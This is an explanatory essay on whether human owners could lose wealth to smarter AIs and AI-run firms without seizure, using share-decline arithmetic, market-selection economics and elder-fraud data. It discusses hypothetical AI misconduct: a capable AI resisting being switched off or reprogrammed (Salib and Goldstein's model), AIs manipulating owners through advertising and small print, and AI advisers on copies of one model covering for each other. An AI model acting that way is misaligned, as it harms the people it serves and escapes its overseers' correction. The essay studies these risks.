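# Could Secure Property Still Be Lost to Smarter Counterparties and AI Managers?

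## How can an owner with secure title still lose wealth?

Property law protects owners against theft, trespass and, in most countries, confiscation by the state without compensation, but much less against their own decisions. A woman who sells her house for half its value, gives her savings to a flatterer or lets a dishonest manager run her investments can end up poor even though nobody ever disputed her ownership. Economists and lawyers have long studied such losses among older people, buyers of financial products and beneficiaries of trusts. These losses now matter to the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) because some writers expect that humans will live among AIs more capable than themselves, do little or no paid work, and live on what they own.

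An owner can lose wealth without seizure, through their own transactions, gifts or delegated management, while property law stays in force and everyone respects their title. Seizure means taking property by force, or by changing the law, without the owner's agreement.

### The power to transfer

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of powers. The owner of a flat may live in it (use), keep others out (exclude), let it and collect the rent (income), and sell it, give it away, pledge it for a loan or put it in a manager's hands (transfer). Secure title means that courts and police uphold all of these powers. Using the power of transfer can end the other three. Once the owner has signed the deed of sale, the buyer has the right to use the flat, exclude others and collect the rent, and the courts protect the buyer's rights instead of the seller's. A well-run legal system enforces this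 change more reliably than a bad one.

An owner who could not transfer a flat could not lose it in a bad sale, though it might still burn down or fall in value. The owner also could not borrow against it, or sell it and move. Money is property too, so every purchase is a transfer, and a person who lives on dividends has to make transfers every week to buy food.

Wealth can leave by four routes, and small invented cases are enough to show them.

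- **A bad bargain.** A farmer sells a field for $50,000 to a buyer who knows, as the farmer does not, that a railway company will pay $400,000 for it.
- **Persuasion to give or spend.** A widower sends most of his savings to a caller who has spent months becoming his friend. He knows exactly how much he is sending, and he wants to send it.
- **A product the buyer cannot value.** A saver pays $10,000 for a bond whose payout depends on the worst performer among several share indices. A specialist would price it at $9,300, but the saver has no way of working that out.
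- **A disloyal manager.** A trustee sells a building that she manages for a child to her own brother's company, cheaply. The child takes no part in the decision.

Courts in many places would let the farmer's sale stand, because a buyer usually has no duty to share what he has found out. The trustee, however, has broken the law, and the child can sue, though any recovery depends on somebody noticing the breach. Both cases still count as loss without seizure, because no one has changed or suspended the rules of property.

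An agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal. In computing, the word has a narrower meaning, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is someone the law requires to act for another's benefit, with duties of loyalty and care. A counterparty is the other side of a deal and owes no special loyalty. Information asymmetry means that one side knows something relevant that the other does not. The railway buyer, a counterparty, and the trustee, an agent, both have this advantage, but only the trustee has a duty not to exploit it.

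"Losing wealth" can also mean either having less wealth or having a smaller share of the total. Suppose an owner has $1 million in an economy whose total wealth is $100 million. Some years later she has $1.2 million and the total has reached $1 billion. Her wealth has risen by a fifth, but her share has dropped from 1 per cent to 0.12 per cent. She may be content with that, since most of what she buys may be cheaper and better, but she will be at a disadvantage when she bids for things in fixed supply, such as land, or competes for political influence. A falling share alone is also poor evidence of exploitation, because a person's share falls whenever others save more or earn higher returns, even if that person never makes a bad deal.

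### Why AIs might respect human property

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi proposes making AIs safer by letting them own things. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. Under his proposal, AIs with lasting goals would have the right to earn wages, make contracts, and own land, shares and bonds. He expects such AIs to leave human property alone out of self-interest.

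Assadi treats secure property as the solution to a coordination game, a situation in which each party does best by following the rule it expects the others to follow. If some owners lose everything by force, the rest fear they may be next, and they work and invest less. His example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution and take it, and they would win a war over it. Assadi argues that they hold back chiefly because nobody else's property would look safe afterwards. He also points to Russia after 1917, where industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent under the Bolshevik confiscations. The confiscations cannot account for the whole collapse, because there was also a civil war, but few economists would doubt that they contributed to it.

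The argument does not depend on humans being useful, so Assadi can accept a future in which human labour is obsolete and humans are "pure rentiers", living on income from property. In episode 48 of his AI safety podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan raised the objection that these humans, unlike Alaskans, would produce nothing, so the AIs could exclude the unproductive and keep property rights for themselves. Assadi replied that the weakest working AIs will also be obsolete one day and have savings to protect, so they will not want a norm that lets the strong liquidate the useless. This reply works best if AI progress continues, so that each generation of AIs expects a better one to overtake it. It also requires a world of many AIs, none able to win alone and none able to coordinate perfectly. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway burst of self-improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10 per cent, because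 the supply of chips would be fixed during the burst and the AIs would have to generate all their own training data.

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar proposal by a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. AIs are currently the property of the companies that make them. A company has every reason to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own, and a capable AI with such goals has every reason to resist. In their model this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A treaty not to attack would not help, because the losing side could not enforce it after an attack. Small contracts, however, are enforceable. Humans might trade computing power for a cancer cure, and over billions of such exchanges the expected value of continuing to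 trade exceeds that of winning a war. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that AIs need rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over wrongs done to them. Salib also makes this case in AXRP's *44* (2025).

Assadi names two differences between this proposal and his own. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labour, and they take the AIs' goals as given, whereas he thinks wage rights would push companies to build AIs that willingly repay the cost of their training. The difference over labour matters more for owners. Salib and Goldstein think human work may keep its value for longer than many expect because of comparative advantage. Even if AIs do every job better, their time may be so valuable that they gain more by leaving the less valuable jobs to humans. A human who still earns wages can rebuild after a bad deal. Assadi's rentier has only capital, and in the world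 he and Filan describe, AIs do basically all the work, so the rentier buys from AIs and owns companies that AIs run.

Neither proposal has much detail about the terms on which humans and AIs would deal. Salib and Goldstein's contracts make both sides better off because each gives up something it values less than what it gets. That holds when each side knows what it is giving and getting, but the farmer and the bond buyer did not. A contract that benefits both sides may still give one of them nearly all the gain. Salib and Goldstein point out that courts could punish AIs for fraud if the AIs had property to lose, but much of what happens on the four routes would not count as fraud.

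Assadi points out that a man selling ice cream on a beach has none of Amazon's lawyers or software, yet his property is safe from expropriation by Amazon. Assadi's argument relies on the fear of being next, but that fear is about confiscation, and an AI that obtains a human's land through a valid contract sets no precedent for confiscating anything. Respect for property requires enforcing that contract. Part of Assadi's reasoning may still hold, since weaker AIs would also fear sharp dealing by stronger ones and might want rules against it. But they would want rules suited to their own level of understanding, which need not help a human. Assadi's essay also describes a plan for shrinking a people's holdings without open confiscation. In his account, Thomas Jefferson expected Native Americans who took up more efficient farming to need far less land, and thought it would then be easy to take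 most of it without harming them.

### Dispossession within the rules

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place, argued that AI smarter than any human would very likely pursue the wrong goals and that building it would be lethally dangerous. One critic raised the objection in the comments, replying that markets would contain such systems. There would be many AI firms, and a cat-food company that tried to conquer the world to make more cat food would lose to rivals who kept improving the flavour and to governments with AIs of their own. The critic added that theft and murder destroy more than they yield, so a system that prevents them should outlast the arrival of AI.

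Another participant countered that firms far smarter than today's, driven by profit and without any built-in goodwill toward humans, could dispossess most people (originally "all") without breaking the rules. They could use practices that are already accepted, such as manipulative advertising, contracts with small print, the capture of regulators and lobbying for new laws. Advertising and small print lead to loss without seizure. Lobbying does too when it weakens the rules that protect buyers, but when it produces a law that strips owners of their title, the state seizes their property by law.

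That distinction also weakens the supporting historical example, the enclosure of common land in England, much of which was carried out by Act of Parliament. The critic's side raised a different objection: England went on to lead the industrial revolution, and living standards eventually rose for every class. The reply was that this did little for the villagers who lost their access to land and mostly died as landless labourers. Both statements can be true, because an economy can grow while a particular group of owners is ruined. If the winners from AI were a great many AIs and a handful of humans, comparing the number of winners with the number of losers would not reassure the rest of humanity.

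The critic had a better reply about lawyers and accountants, who write the contracts and keep the books and could in principle conspire to sign over all their clients' wealth to themselves. They settle for high fees and some protection from competition, because moderate rent is safer and easier to organise than taking everything. His opponents pointed out that these professions would look more dangerous if they outnumbered their clients and thought much faster. Even moderate rent may be enough to erode an owner's wealth, since a small annual disadvantage compounds.

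The other substantial reply was that people would have their own AI advocates, as they now have lawyers and financial advisers. Faithful advisers would build up better records than deceptive ones, and rival advisers could earn rewards for exposing each other. A sceptic objected that two AIs might agree on everything a human can check within three months but disagree about what a decision will lead to in five years, leaving the human no good way to choose between them. The defenders answered that most claims can eventually be checked, at some expense. That is true, but the owner may make an irreversible sale first. The scheme also depends on the advisers being real rivals, and several advisers running on copies of one model might well cover for each other.

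### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case for loss without seizure runs as follows.

1. **A capability gap exists.** AIs come to exceed human owners by a wide margin in the skills that decide deals, such as valuing assets, influencing people, and drafting and reading terms.
2. **The gap can be turned into gains.** AIs, or the people and firms that use them, can profit from that margin at the owners' expense while leaving title intact.
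3. **The gains persist.** Owners do not win the losses back, and the losses recur instead of stopping after a few painful lessons.
4. **Protections fail.** Competition, courts, regulators, loyal advisers, refusal to trade and legal limits on transfer do not, even together, keep the losses small.

Human owners therefore end up with a small and shrinking share of wealth even though nobody has seized anything. They become poorer in absolute terms only if their losses exceed whatever growth the AIs bring to the value of human assets.

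A capability gap alone does little to show that owners will lose wealth. Banks already understand their products far better than most of their customers do, and most households with savings have kept them. But the four premises are connected in a way that strengthens the pessimistic case. The wider the gap, the harder it is for a judge, regulator or adviser to recognise a bad deal that the owner has missed, so evidence that protections work between humans of unequal skill does not show that they would work across a much larger gap.

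## How fast does a small disadvantage shrink an owner's share of wealth?

If owners lose a little to AIs every year, the drop in their share of wealth depends on the size of the yearly disadvantage and how long it lasts. A group can lose most of its share over several lifetimes even if the disadvantage is too small to notice within one.

### The share formula

Suppose humans own 90 per cent of all wealth and AIs own the other 10 per cent. AI wealth grows at a rate of g a year and human wealth at g − d, so d is the human disadvantage. After t years AI wealth has grown by a factor of e^(gt), where e is about 2.718, and human wealth by a factor of e^((g − d)t). Dividing human wealth by AI wealth cancels g and leaves:

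ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(−dt)

The ratio starts at 90 to 10, or 9. If d is 1 per cent, it falls over a century to 9 × e^(−1), or about 3.3. The human share is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio, so it is 3.3 out of 4.3, or 77 per cent. After 500 years the ratio is 9 × e^(−5), about 0.06, and the share is 6 per cent. With d at 5 per cent, humans reach the same 6 per cent in a single century, because only the product of d and t matters. Other combinations, all starting from 90 per cent, give these human shares:

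| Yearly disadvantage (d) | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 88% | 85% | 77% | 42% |
| 1% | 85% | 77% | 55% | 6% |
| 2% | 77% | 55% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 42% | 6% | 0.04% | almost nothing |

The share falls by roughly d × share × (1 − share) each year, so it falls fastest when the two sides hold equal wealth. With d at 1 per cent, humans lose about a tenth of a percentage point in the first year. After about 220 years they are down to half and losing a quarter of a point a year. Small losses in the first few decades would therefore be weak evidence that the share is safe.

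Human wealth itself rises as long as g is larger than d. If AI wealth grows by 8 per cent a year and human wealth by 3 per cent, humans are about twenty times richer after a century, even though their share has dropped from 90 to 6 per cent. If AI wealth grows by only 3 per cent and d is still 5 per cent, human wealth shrinks by 2 per cent a year, and about 86 per cent of it is gone after a century.

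Bad bargains are only one possible source of d. A rentier who earns 5 per cent a year and spends 2 per cent of her wealth on living falls behind an AI that also earns 5 per cent but reinvests it all. Her d is 2 per cent, though nobody has cheated or outwitted her. Occasional large losses also add to d. A deal that costs an owner a tenth of her wealth once every ten years has about the same effect as growing 1 percentage point a year more slowly.

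The formula understates how fast the human share declines if the money humans lose goes to AIs. Suppose all wealth grows at the same rate, but every year humans lose 1 per cent of theirs to AIs in bad deals. The human share then falls from 90 to 33 per cent in a century, rather than to the 77 per cent the formula gives. The decline is faster because humans start with nine times as much wealth as the AIs, so the first 1 per cent they lose adds 9 per cent to AI wealth. On the routes described earlier (a cheap field, a flatterer, an overpriced bond, a disloyal trustee), somebody else usually gets the money.

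### Market selection

Since the 1950s economists have argued about whether trade moves wealth towards the people who understand the world best. Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman reasoned that managers need not know how to maximise profit, because firms that happen to act as if their managers knew how will grow, and the others will run out of money. Other economists extended the idea to investors, arguing that traders who forecast better accumulate wealth and so gain more influence over prices. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis and survey the attempts to prove it.

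Alvaro Sandroni gave a formal version in 2000. In his model, if traders are equally patient, only those with correct expectations survive in the long run. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended the result to complete markets, provided the total size of the economy stays within fixed limits. Markets are complete when traders can bet on every event that might matter, so two people who disagree can always bet against each other. Under these conditions, a trader's survival depends only on her patience and the accuracy of her beliefs, not on her taste for risk.

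The simplest case in Blume and Easley's survey resembles repeated betting. In each round either event A or event B happens, and traders can buy one security that pays $1 if A happens and another that pays $1 if B happens. The traders have logarithmic utility, meaning every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a trader saves a fixed fraction of her wealth in each round and splits the savings according to her beliefs. If she thinks A has a 60 per cent chance, she puts 60 per cent of the savings into the security that pays if A happens.

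Suppose the true chance of A is 60 per cent. A rival knows this, but the owner thinks it is 50 per cent, and each of them invests $100. A security that pays $1 if A happens settles at a price of 55 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth, and one that pays $1 if B happens instead costs 45 cents. The owner's money buys about 91 units of A and 111 of B, and the rival's buys about 109 of A and 89 of B. The owner therefore ends up with about $91 to the rival's $109 if A happens, and about $111 to the rival's $89 if B happens.

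Each A therefore multiplies the ratio of the owner's wealth to the rival's by 0.5/0.6, and each B multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.020 per round

The number 0.020 is the relative entropy between the true odds and the owner's odds, a standard measure of how far a belief is from the truth. It plays the same role as d in the share formula, but per round instead of per year. At this rate, the ratio typically halves about every 34 rounds.

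The rival has not lied, and both trade at the same public price. The owner wins four rounds out of ten and gains more in a winning round than she loses in a losing one. After 34 rounds she still has about one chance in four of being ahead, so she could easily blame her losses on bad luck for years.

If the owner believed 55 per cent instead of 50, the ratio would halve only about every 136 rounds, because closing half of a knowledge gap cuts the loss per round by about three quarters. How long a round lasts depends on how often the owner bets. If AIs can draw owners into a new bet every day, 34 rounds take about a month. If the owner makes one real decision a year, they take a generation.

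The proof that the better-informed trader wins depends on conditions that real markets often fail to meet, such as traders being equally patient. In Blume and Easley's model, a trader's survival depends on an index, which is the logarithm of the fraction of wealth she saves each round minus the relative entropy between the true odds and her beliefs. An owner who saves 97 per cent of her wealth each round will narrowly outlast a rival who saves 95 per cent, even if the rival knows the odds exactly and her own estimate is off by ten percentage points. Differences in saving could favour humans if AIs spend heavily on their own projects, but would hurt them if AIs need little and reinvest the rest.

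When markets are incomplete, the trader with accurate beliefs can be the one whose share shrinks. Blume and Easley give an example in which the only asset turns every dollar into two. One trader knows this, and another wrongly expects three. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the accurate trader has no security to bet against him with. By the tenth period the accurate trader holds under 3 per cent of their combined wealth. Blume and Easley call the example contrived, but the problem is common in practice because there is no market for betting on most of the things people are wrong about.

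The result can also fail in an economy that grows without limit, because survival then also depends on how willing traders are to put off consumption. An economy growing rapidly because of AI would be of that kind. Private information is even harder to model. Blume and Easley report one elaborate example, by George Mailath and Sandroni, in which better-informed traders drive out the rest under some conditions. They also report a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders do not vanish. Blume and Easley concluded in 2008 that economists had little to say about market selection when traders have different information, the case that matters most for owners dealing with AIs.

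In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders persist also depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's gains, and on the difference in the frictions the two types face. The model uses replicator dynamics, an equation from biology in which a type spreads when it does better than average. Blume and Easley criticized such models in their earlier survey because economists often chose the equation out of habit, with little reason to think traders behave that way.

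Bradford De Long and colleagues suggested in 1991 that poorly informed, overconfident traders could do well as a group even though most of them fail, because they take more risk and the few who get lucky grow rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth. If so, a handful of very successful investors might keep up the human share. Blume and Easley answered that the argument works only with infinitely many traders. With any finite number, each poorly informed trader's share eventually falls to nothing, so the group's share does too.

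*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who are wrong about the average growth rate of the economy. If everyone has the same preferences, these investors' share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero, but with realistic numbers Yan found the process "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences could let an investor with badly wrong beliefs come to dominate the market. This suggests that ordinary misjudgements about the economy would take a very long time to ruin anybody. Because Yan's investors make only one mistake, the result is less reassuring about AIs that find a new mistake to profit from in every transaction, where the losses add up.

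### Returns that rise with wealth

Apart from market selection, which concerns what people believe, wealth can also concentrate because richer people save more and earn more on their savings. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) argued that, for these two reasons, inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt it. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

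Trammell's reason is that capital and labour have needed each other. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and the wages of people who can swing them rise. This has limited how far capital accumulation alone could drive inequality. Robots that need no human hands would remove that limit. Returns would no longer fall much as capital accumulates, rising wages would no longer narrow the gap, and whoever saves more or earns more would pull further ahead each year. Developing countries and young people would also lose work as their main way of catching up.

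The evidence on returns that Trammell takes from Piketty concerns American university endowments. Between 1980 and 2010, returns rose with the size of the endowment, and the largest endowments earned unusually high returns. Piketty attributes this to large funds' ability to hire better managers and make investments that small funds cannot. The finding shows that size can bring an advantage, but not how large the advantage is for ordinary people, because a permanent fund can take risks that a pensioner can't.

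Trammell adds a reason to expect the gap to last. New firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when mostly founders, early employees and large investors can own them. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Much of a young firm's value now lies in technology that it keeps secret, so outsiders cannot tell what it is worth without expensive investigation. A large investor can spread that cost over a large stake, but a saver with $5,000 cannot. AI might make the investigation cheap. Trammell thinks the outcome depends on whether financial services improve faster than firms become harder to value, but he doubts that the poor will ever earn higher returns than the rich.

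If everybody faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, income inequality would still settle at a very high level. Trammell illustrates this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives all the income. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The richest 1 per cent of American households already own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1 per cent. Even if humans as a whole kept 90 per cent of all wealth, most people could own very little of it.

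According to Trammell, the people who end up owning nearly everything will be those who start out richest, save the most, commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and invest roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithmic traders in Blume and Easley's example follow this rule. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, Trammell writes, people who invest this way will almost certainly own almost everything in the long run. He assumes that people with equal budgets will eventually get equally good advice from AIs, so his result does not require some investors to be cleverer than others.

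He concludes that only a worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital can keep inequality in wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extreme. He admits that countries would find it hard to agree on one, since owners could move their robot factories to a country that did not tax them.

Throughout the essay, AIs are capital that humans own. Trammell expects entrepreneurs to become "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". If AIs could own property, as Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, propose, the likely winners would be quite different. AIs would start out poor, but they could be more patient than people and could follow the Kelly rule without getting nervous. Trammell notes that it may be much easier to make an AI commit to a policy than a human. Over a long enough period, these advantages would outweigh a poor start, unless large investors' access to better investments kept the early owners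 ahead.

### The landed aristocracy and the leak that compounds

One reader objected in a reply to Trammell that capital would probably end up belonging to AIs and the human share would fall to roughly zero. The reader cited an argument that compares human owners with the landed aristocracy at the time of the Industrial Revolution. Before then, aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of what counted as capital, which was land. Industrialisation needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to profit from it. Within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, in many countries without any revolution.

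One of several proposed reasons for this decline is that capital changed form. Factories, railways and machines earned more than fields, and people who started with small sums grew rich by building them. In an AI economy, the new capital might be computing power or the AI systems themselves, and owners of houses and old companies might be slow to invest in it.

Spreading money across the whole economy would solve that problem, but it is hard to do. An index fund holds companies that are already large enough to be listed. In a period of upheaval, most of the growth comes from firms that do not exist yet or do not need outside money, so an owner who buys the fund may miss most of it.

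Owners also have little control over the firms they invest in. Managers know the business from the inside and pay closer attention to it than investors who hold shares in many companies. By this argument, the gap in knowledge and attention would widen if AIs ran the firms.

Some of the gains also leak to newcomers. A landlord who knew what a field could yield could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. The same landlord had little idea what a cotton mill on that field would earn, and other landlords were competing for the mill owner's business, so the mill owner kept most of the gain. To capture everything, the owners of capital would have to charge each borrower exactly the most that borrower could pay. They will always miss something, and newcomers keep what they miss and reinvest it. On this argument, even a 1 per cent leak in each round of growth compounds until the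 original owners' share is close to zero, and this happens sooner when the economy grows faster.

A 1 per cent disadvantage does shrink an owner's share of wealth, but very slowly. Suppose newcomers receive 1 per cent of all new wealth, and existing owners, including earlier newcomers, divide the other 99 per cent in proportion to what they hold. Each time the economy doubles, the original owners' share shrinks by about 0.7 per cent of itself. After ten doublings, when the economy is about a thousand times larger, they still have 93 per cent of the share they started with. If newcomers instead receive half of all new wealth, ten doublings leave the original owners with only 3 per cent of their starting share. The comparison assumes that newcomers have taken more than half, both in the Industrial Revolution and today. That assumption is a guess rather than a measurement, and the conclusion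 depends on it. Faster growth greatly shortens the time these losses take. At 3 per cent a year, ten doublings take about 230 years, while in an AI economy that doubled every year they would take ten.

The history of Britain's landowners supports part of the comparison, since as a class they lost most of their relative wealth and power. If a class's share of national wealth fell from a half to a twentieth over 150 years (round numbers chosen for the arithmetic), the share formula would put its yearly disadvantage at about 2 per cent, which is less than many people lose to investment fees and poor timing. But the decline came late, and landowners were still among the richest people in Britain in the 1870s, a century after the first cotton mills. Some also profited from the new industries. The Duke of Bridgewater paid for one of the first modern canals in the 1760s to carry coal from his own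 mines, and other families earned fortunes from minerals under their land or from towns that grew on top of it. The Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia, are still extremely rich.

The rest suffered mainly from a fall in grain prices that began in the 1870s, when cheap wheat started arriving from North America. Rents fell too. Many estates already carried heavy debts, and family settlements made land hard to sell in time. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 and raised it repeatedly, and after the First World War landowners sold land on a huge scale. Many of their descendants are comfortable today, but counting only the families that still have titles and houses leaves out those who sold up and disappeared from view.

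Estate duty was a change in the law made against the owners' wishes, so the decline it caused should be classed with seizure. Much of the rest involved no bad contract or dishonest adviser. Landowners kept land that was losing value while other people's assets grew, and the people who overtook them were no cleverer.

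## What does the financial abuse of older people show?

Older people who lose their savings to fraudsters, relatives or guardians resemble the case that worries writers on AI more closely than Britain's landowners do, because the other side often has an advantage in understanding or control. The savings are lost without being seized, but most of the transfers are still crimes or breaches of duty. The law tends to be enforced after the money has gone.

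### How much older people lose

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to online crime in 2025, 59 per cent more than in 2024, according to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)'s *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). They filed 201,266 complaints with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), an increase of 37 per cent. The average loss was $38,500, and 12,444 people lost more than $100,000 each. Investment scams accounted for $3.5 billion of the losses and fake technical support for another $1 billion.

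The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, gave Congress a much smaller total for the same year and age group, about $3 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* that this total came from about 123,000 reports of lost money, and that only 46 per cent of all fraud reports gave the person's age. Victims choose where to complain, and many choose only one agency. The FTC explains in *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) that it leaves IC3 complaints out of its age figures because the two agencies group ages differently. The two totals overlap only in part, so adding them would count some victims twice.

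Most victims don't complain to any official body, so the FTC also estimates older people's actual losses. Its estimate is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion for 2025 and $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion for 2024, when reported losses were $2.4 billion.

The FTC starts from a study by one of its economists, Devesh Raval, who took the customer records from nine fraud cases and checked how many of those customers had complained. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2 per cent had. In cases with larger average losses, 6.7 per cent had. Dividing reported losses by these rates gives an estimate of all losses, so $1 million in reported small losses stands for $50 million in real ones. The arithmetic for older people, worked from the FTC's rounded figures, looks like this:

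| Size of each loss | Reported, 2024 | Estimate if 6.7% of large losses are reported | Estimate if all large losses are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.2 billion | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | $76 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $81 billion | $10.1 billion |

(The reported total is higher than $2.4 billion because here the FTC adds some IC3 complaints and assigns ages to people who did not give one.)

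The two estimates differ only in the row for losses of $10,000 or more. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large, so the study gives no direct evidence of how often such victims complain. The high estimate assumes they complain as rarely as people who lost a few thousand dollars, and the low one assumes they all do. Neither seems likely. Campaigners have the same difficulty. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* reaches its estimate of $148.2 billion for victims of all ages simply by multiplying the FBI's $20.9 billion by 7.1.

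Two other American totals are similar in size but measure different things. AARP, an organisation for people over 50, estimated in 2023 that people over 60 lose about $28 billion a year, including losses that nobody reports, with nearly three-quarters of the total going to people they know. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau to which banks report suspicious transactions, received reports of about $27 billion in transactions linked to the exploitation of older people in the year to June 2023. FinCEN's total includes some transactions that were never completed, so it is not a measure of losses.

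The largest of these figures is small beside what older Americans own. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, reports that people over about 62 hold 62 per cent of the nation's wealth. That is very roughly $100 trillion, so a loss of $119.5 billion is about 0.1 per cent of their wealth. In the share formula, a disadvantage of 0.1 per cent a year takes about 700 years to halve the ratio between two groups' wealth. Fraud ruins individual households, but older people as a group have kept almost all their property despite a large and determined criminal industry. An argument from elder fraud to the dispossession of humanity therefore needs to explain why the losses would be so much bigger.

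The losses that older people reported to the FTC rose fivefold between 2020 and 2025. Up to 2024, the number of people reporting any loss grew by only 59 per cent, while the number reporting more than $100,000 grew by 351 per cent. In 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, there were 6,769 reports of losses above $100,000. These were 6 per cent of the total number of reports but accounted for 70 per cent of the money lost. Older people's judgement cannot have become that much worse in five years. Fraudsters changed their methods, using fake trading platforms, first contact through social media and payment in cryptocurrency, which is hard to reverse. Some of the rise may come from greater willingness to report. Still, it looks as if better tools for fraudsters can multiply losses even when their targets stay the same.

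### Who takes the money

Fraudsters who target strangers tend to follow a script. In the cryptocurrency investment scams that the FBI describes, the fraudster first reaches the victim through a text message, an advertisement, social media or a dating app. He then moves the conversation to a private messaging service, introduces supposed experts, and persuades the victim to put money into a fake platform that displays rising profits. If she tries to withdraw it, he tells her to pay invented taxes and fees first. Some victims then pay firms that falsely promise to recover the money. In 2025, 2,529 people aged 60 and over reported such recovery scams, with losses of $540 million that may include the original fraud. These people lost money again after a painful first loss, as the third step of the case for loss without seizure requires.

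Other scripts use fear or affection. A caller claims to be from a bank or the FTC itself, warns that the victim's savings are in danger, and tells her to move them somewhere "safe". Novak describes complaints to the FTC about people who posed as the actor Johnny Depp. One woman in her seventies sent $175,000, and the fraudsters told her to hide the payments from her family. These scams take time, practice and many phone calls, but not exceptional intelligence, and one offender can reach many people. The National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud* gives the Justice Department's latest annual figures, which cover 712 defendants and 711,353 victims, about a thousand victims for each defendant.

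Relatives, friends and paid carers need even less skill, because they already have access. A grandson knows where the bank card is. A carer can ask for a loan or a change to the will when nobody else is in the room. AARP estimates that such people are responsible for most of the money lost, whereas FinCEN classed about four-fifths of its bank reports as scams and only a fifth as theft by someone the victim trusted. The figures probably differ because a bank can easily see that an 80-year-old has started wiring money to a cryptocurrency exchange, but when her son pays for his own groceries with her card, the payments look like hers.

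Some trusted people also hold legal authority. With a power of attorney, a person who can still manage her affairs authorises someone else to act for her. A "durable" power continues after she can no longer make decisions herself, which is usually why she signs it. The attorney, who need not be a lawyer, is a fiduciary. But in most places no court approves the appointment and nobody routinely checks the accounts. The one person entitled to complain may no longer be able to understand them.

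Guardianship rules differ between American states, but typically a relative, hospital or public agency petitions a court, and a judge hears medical and other evidence. If the judge finds that the person cannot manage her affairs, the court appoints a guardian, called a conservator in many states when the job concerns money. The guardian can then close accounts, sell the house and pay the bills, including the guardian's own fees, out of the ward's money. The ward still owns everything, but she loses the power to make those decisions and often the power to make any contract. The guardian has to give the court an inventory of her property and, usually, yearly accounts.

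The financial abuse of older people shows that supervision of those who manage their property can fail badly. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined 20 closed cases in *Guardianships* (2010) and found that guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims, many of them elderly. One guardian, a former taxi driver in Missouri, took more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. Courts had failed to screen guardians properly in 6 of the 20 cases and to supervise them properly in 12. GAO staff also applied for certification as guardians under two false identities, one with bad credit and the other with a dead person's Social Security number, and passed in all four states where they applied.

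GAO picked these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often guardians steal. In 2016 it concluded that the extent of abuse was unknown because courts did not keep the data. Many courts could not reliably say how many guardianships they had. The National Center for State Courts has estimated that about 1.3 million American adults are under guardianship or conservatorship, with at least $50 billion in assets. Most guardians are probably honest, and many are unpaid relatives, but a court that does not know how many guardians it has appointed is unlikely to notice which ones are stealing.

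### Losing judgement without noticing

Dementia damages financial judgement early, often before diagnosis. In *Scam Awareness Related to Incident Alzheimer Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2019), Patricia Boyle and colleagues followed 935 older people in the Chicago area who did not have dementia at the start. A short questionnaire measured their awareness of scams, with items such as whether they found it hard to end a call from a salesperson. Over about six years, 151 developed Alzheimer's dementia. Each step down the awareness scale was associated with about a 50% higher risk of Alzheimer's dementia, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on ordinary cognitive tests. The study measured attitudes but did not track financial losses.

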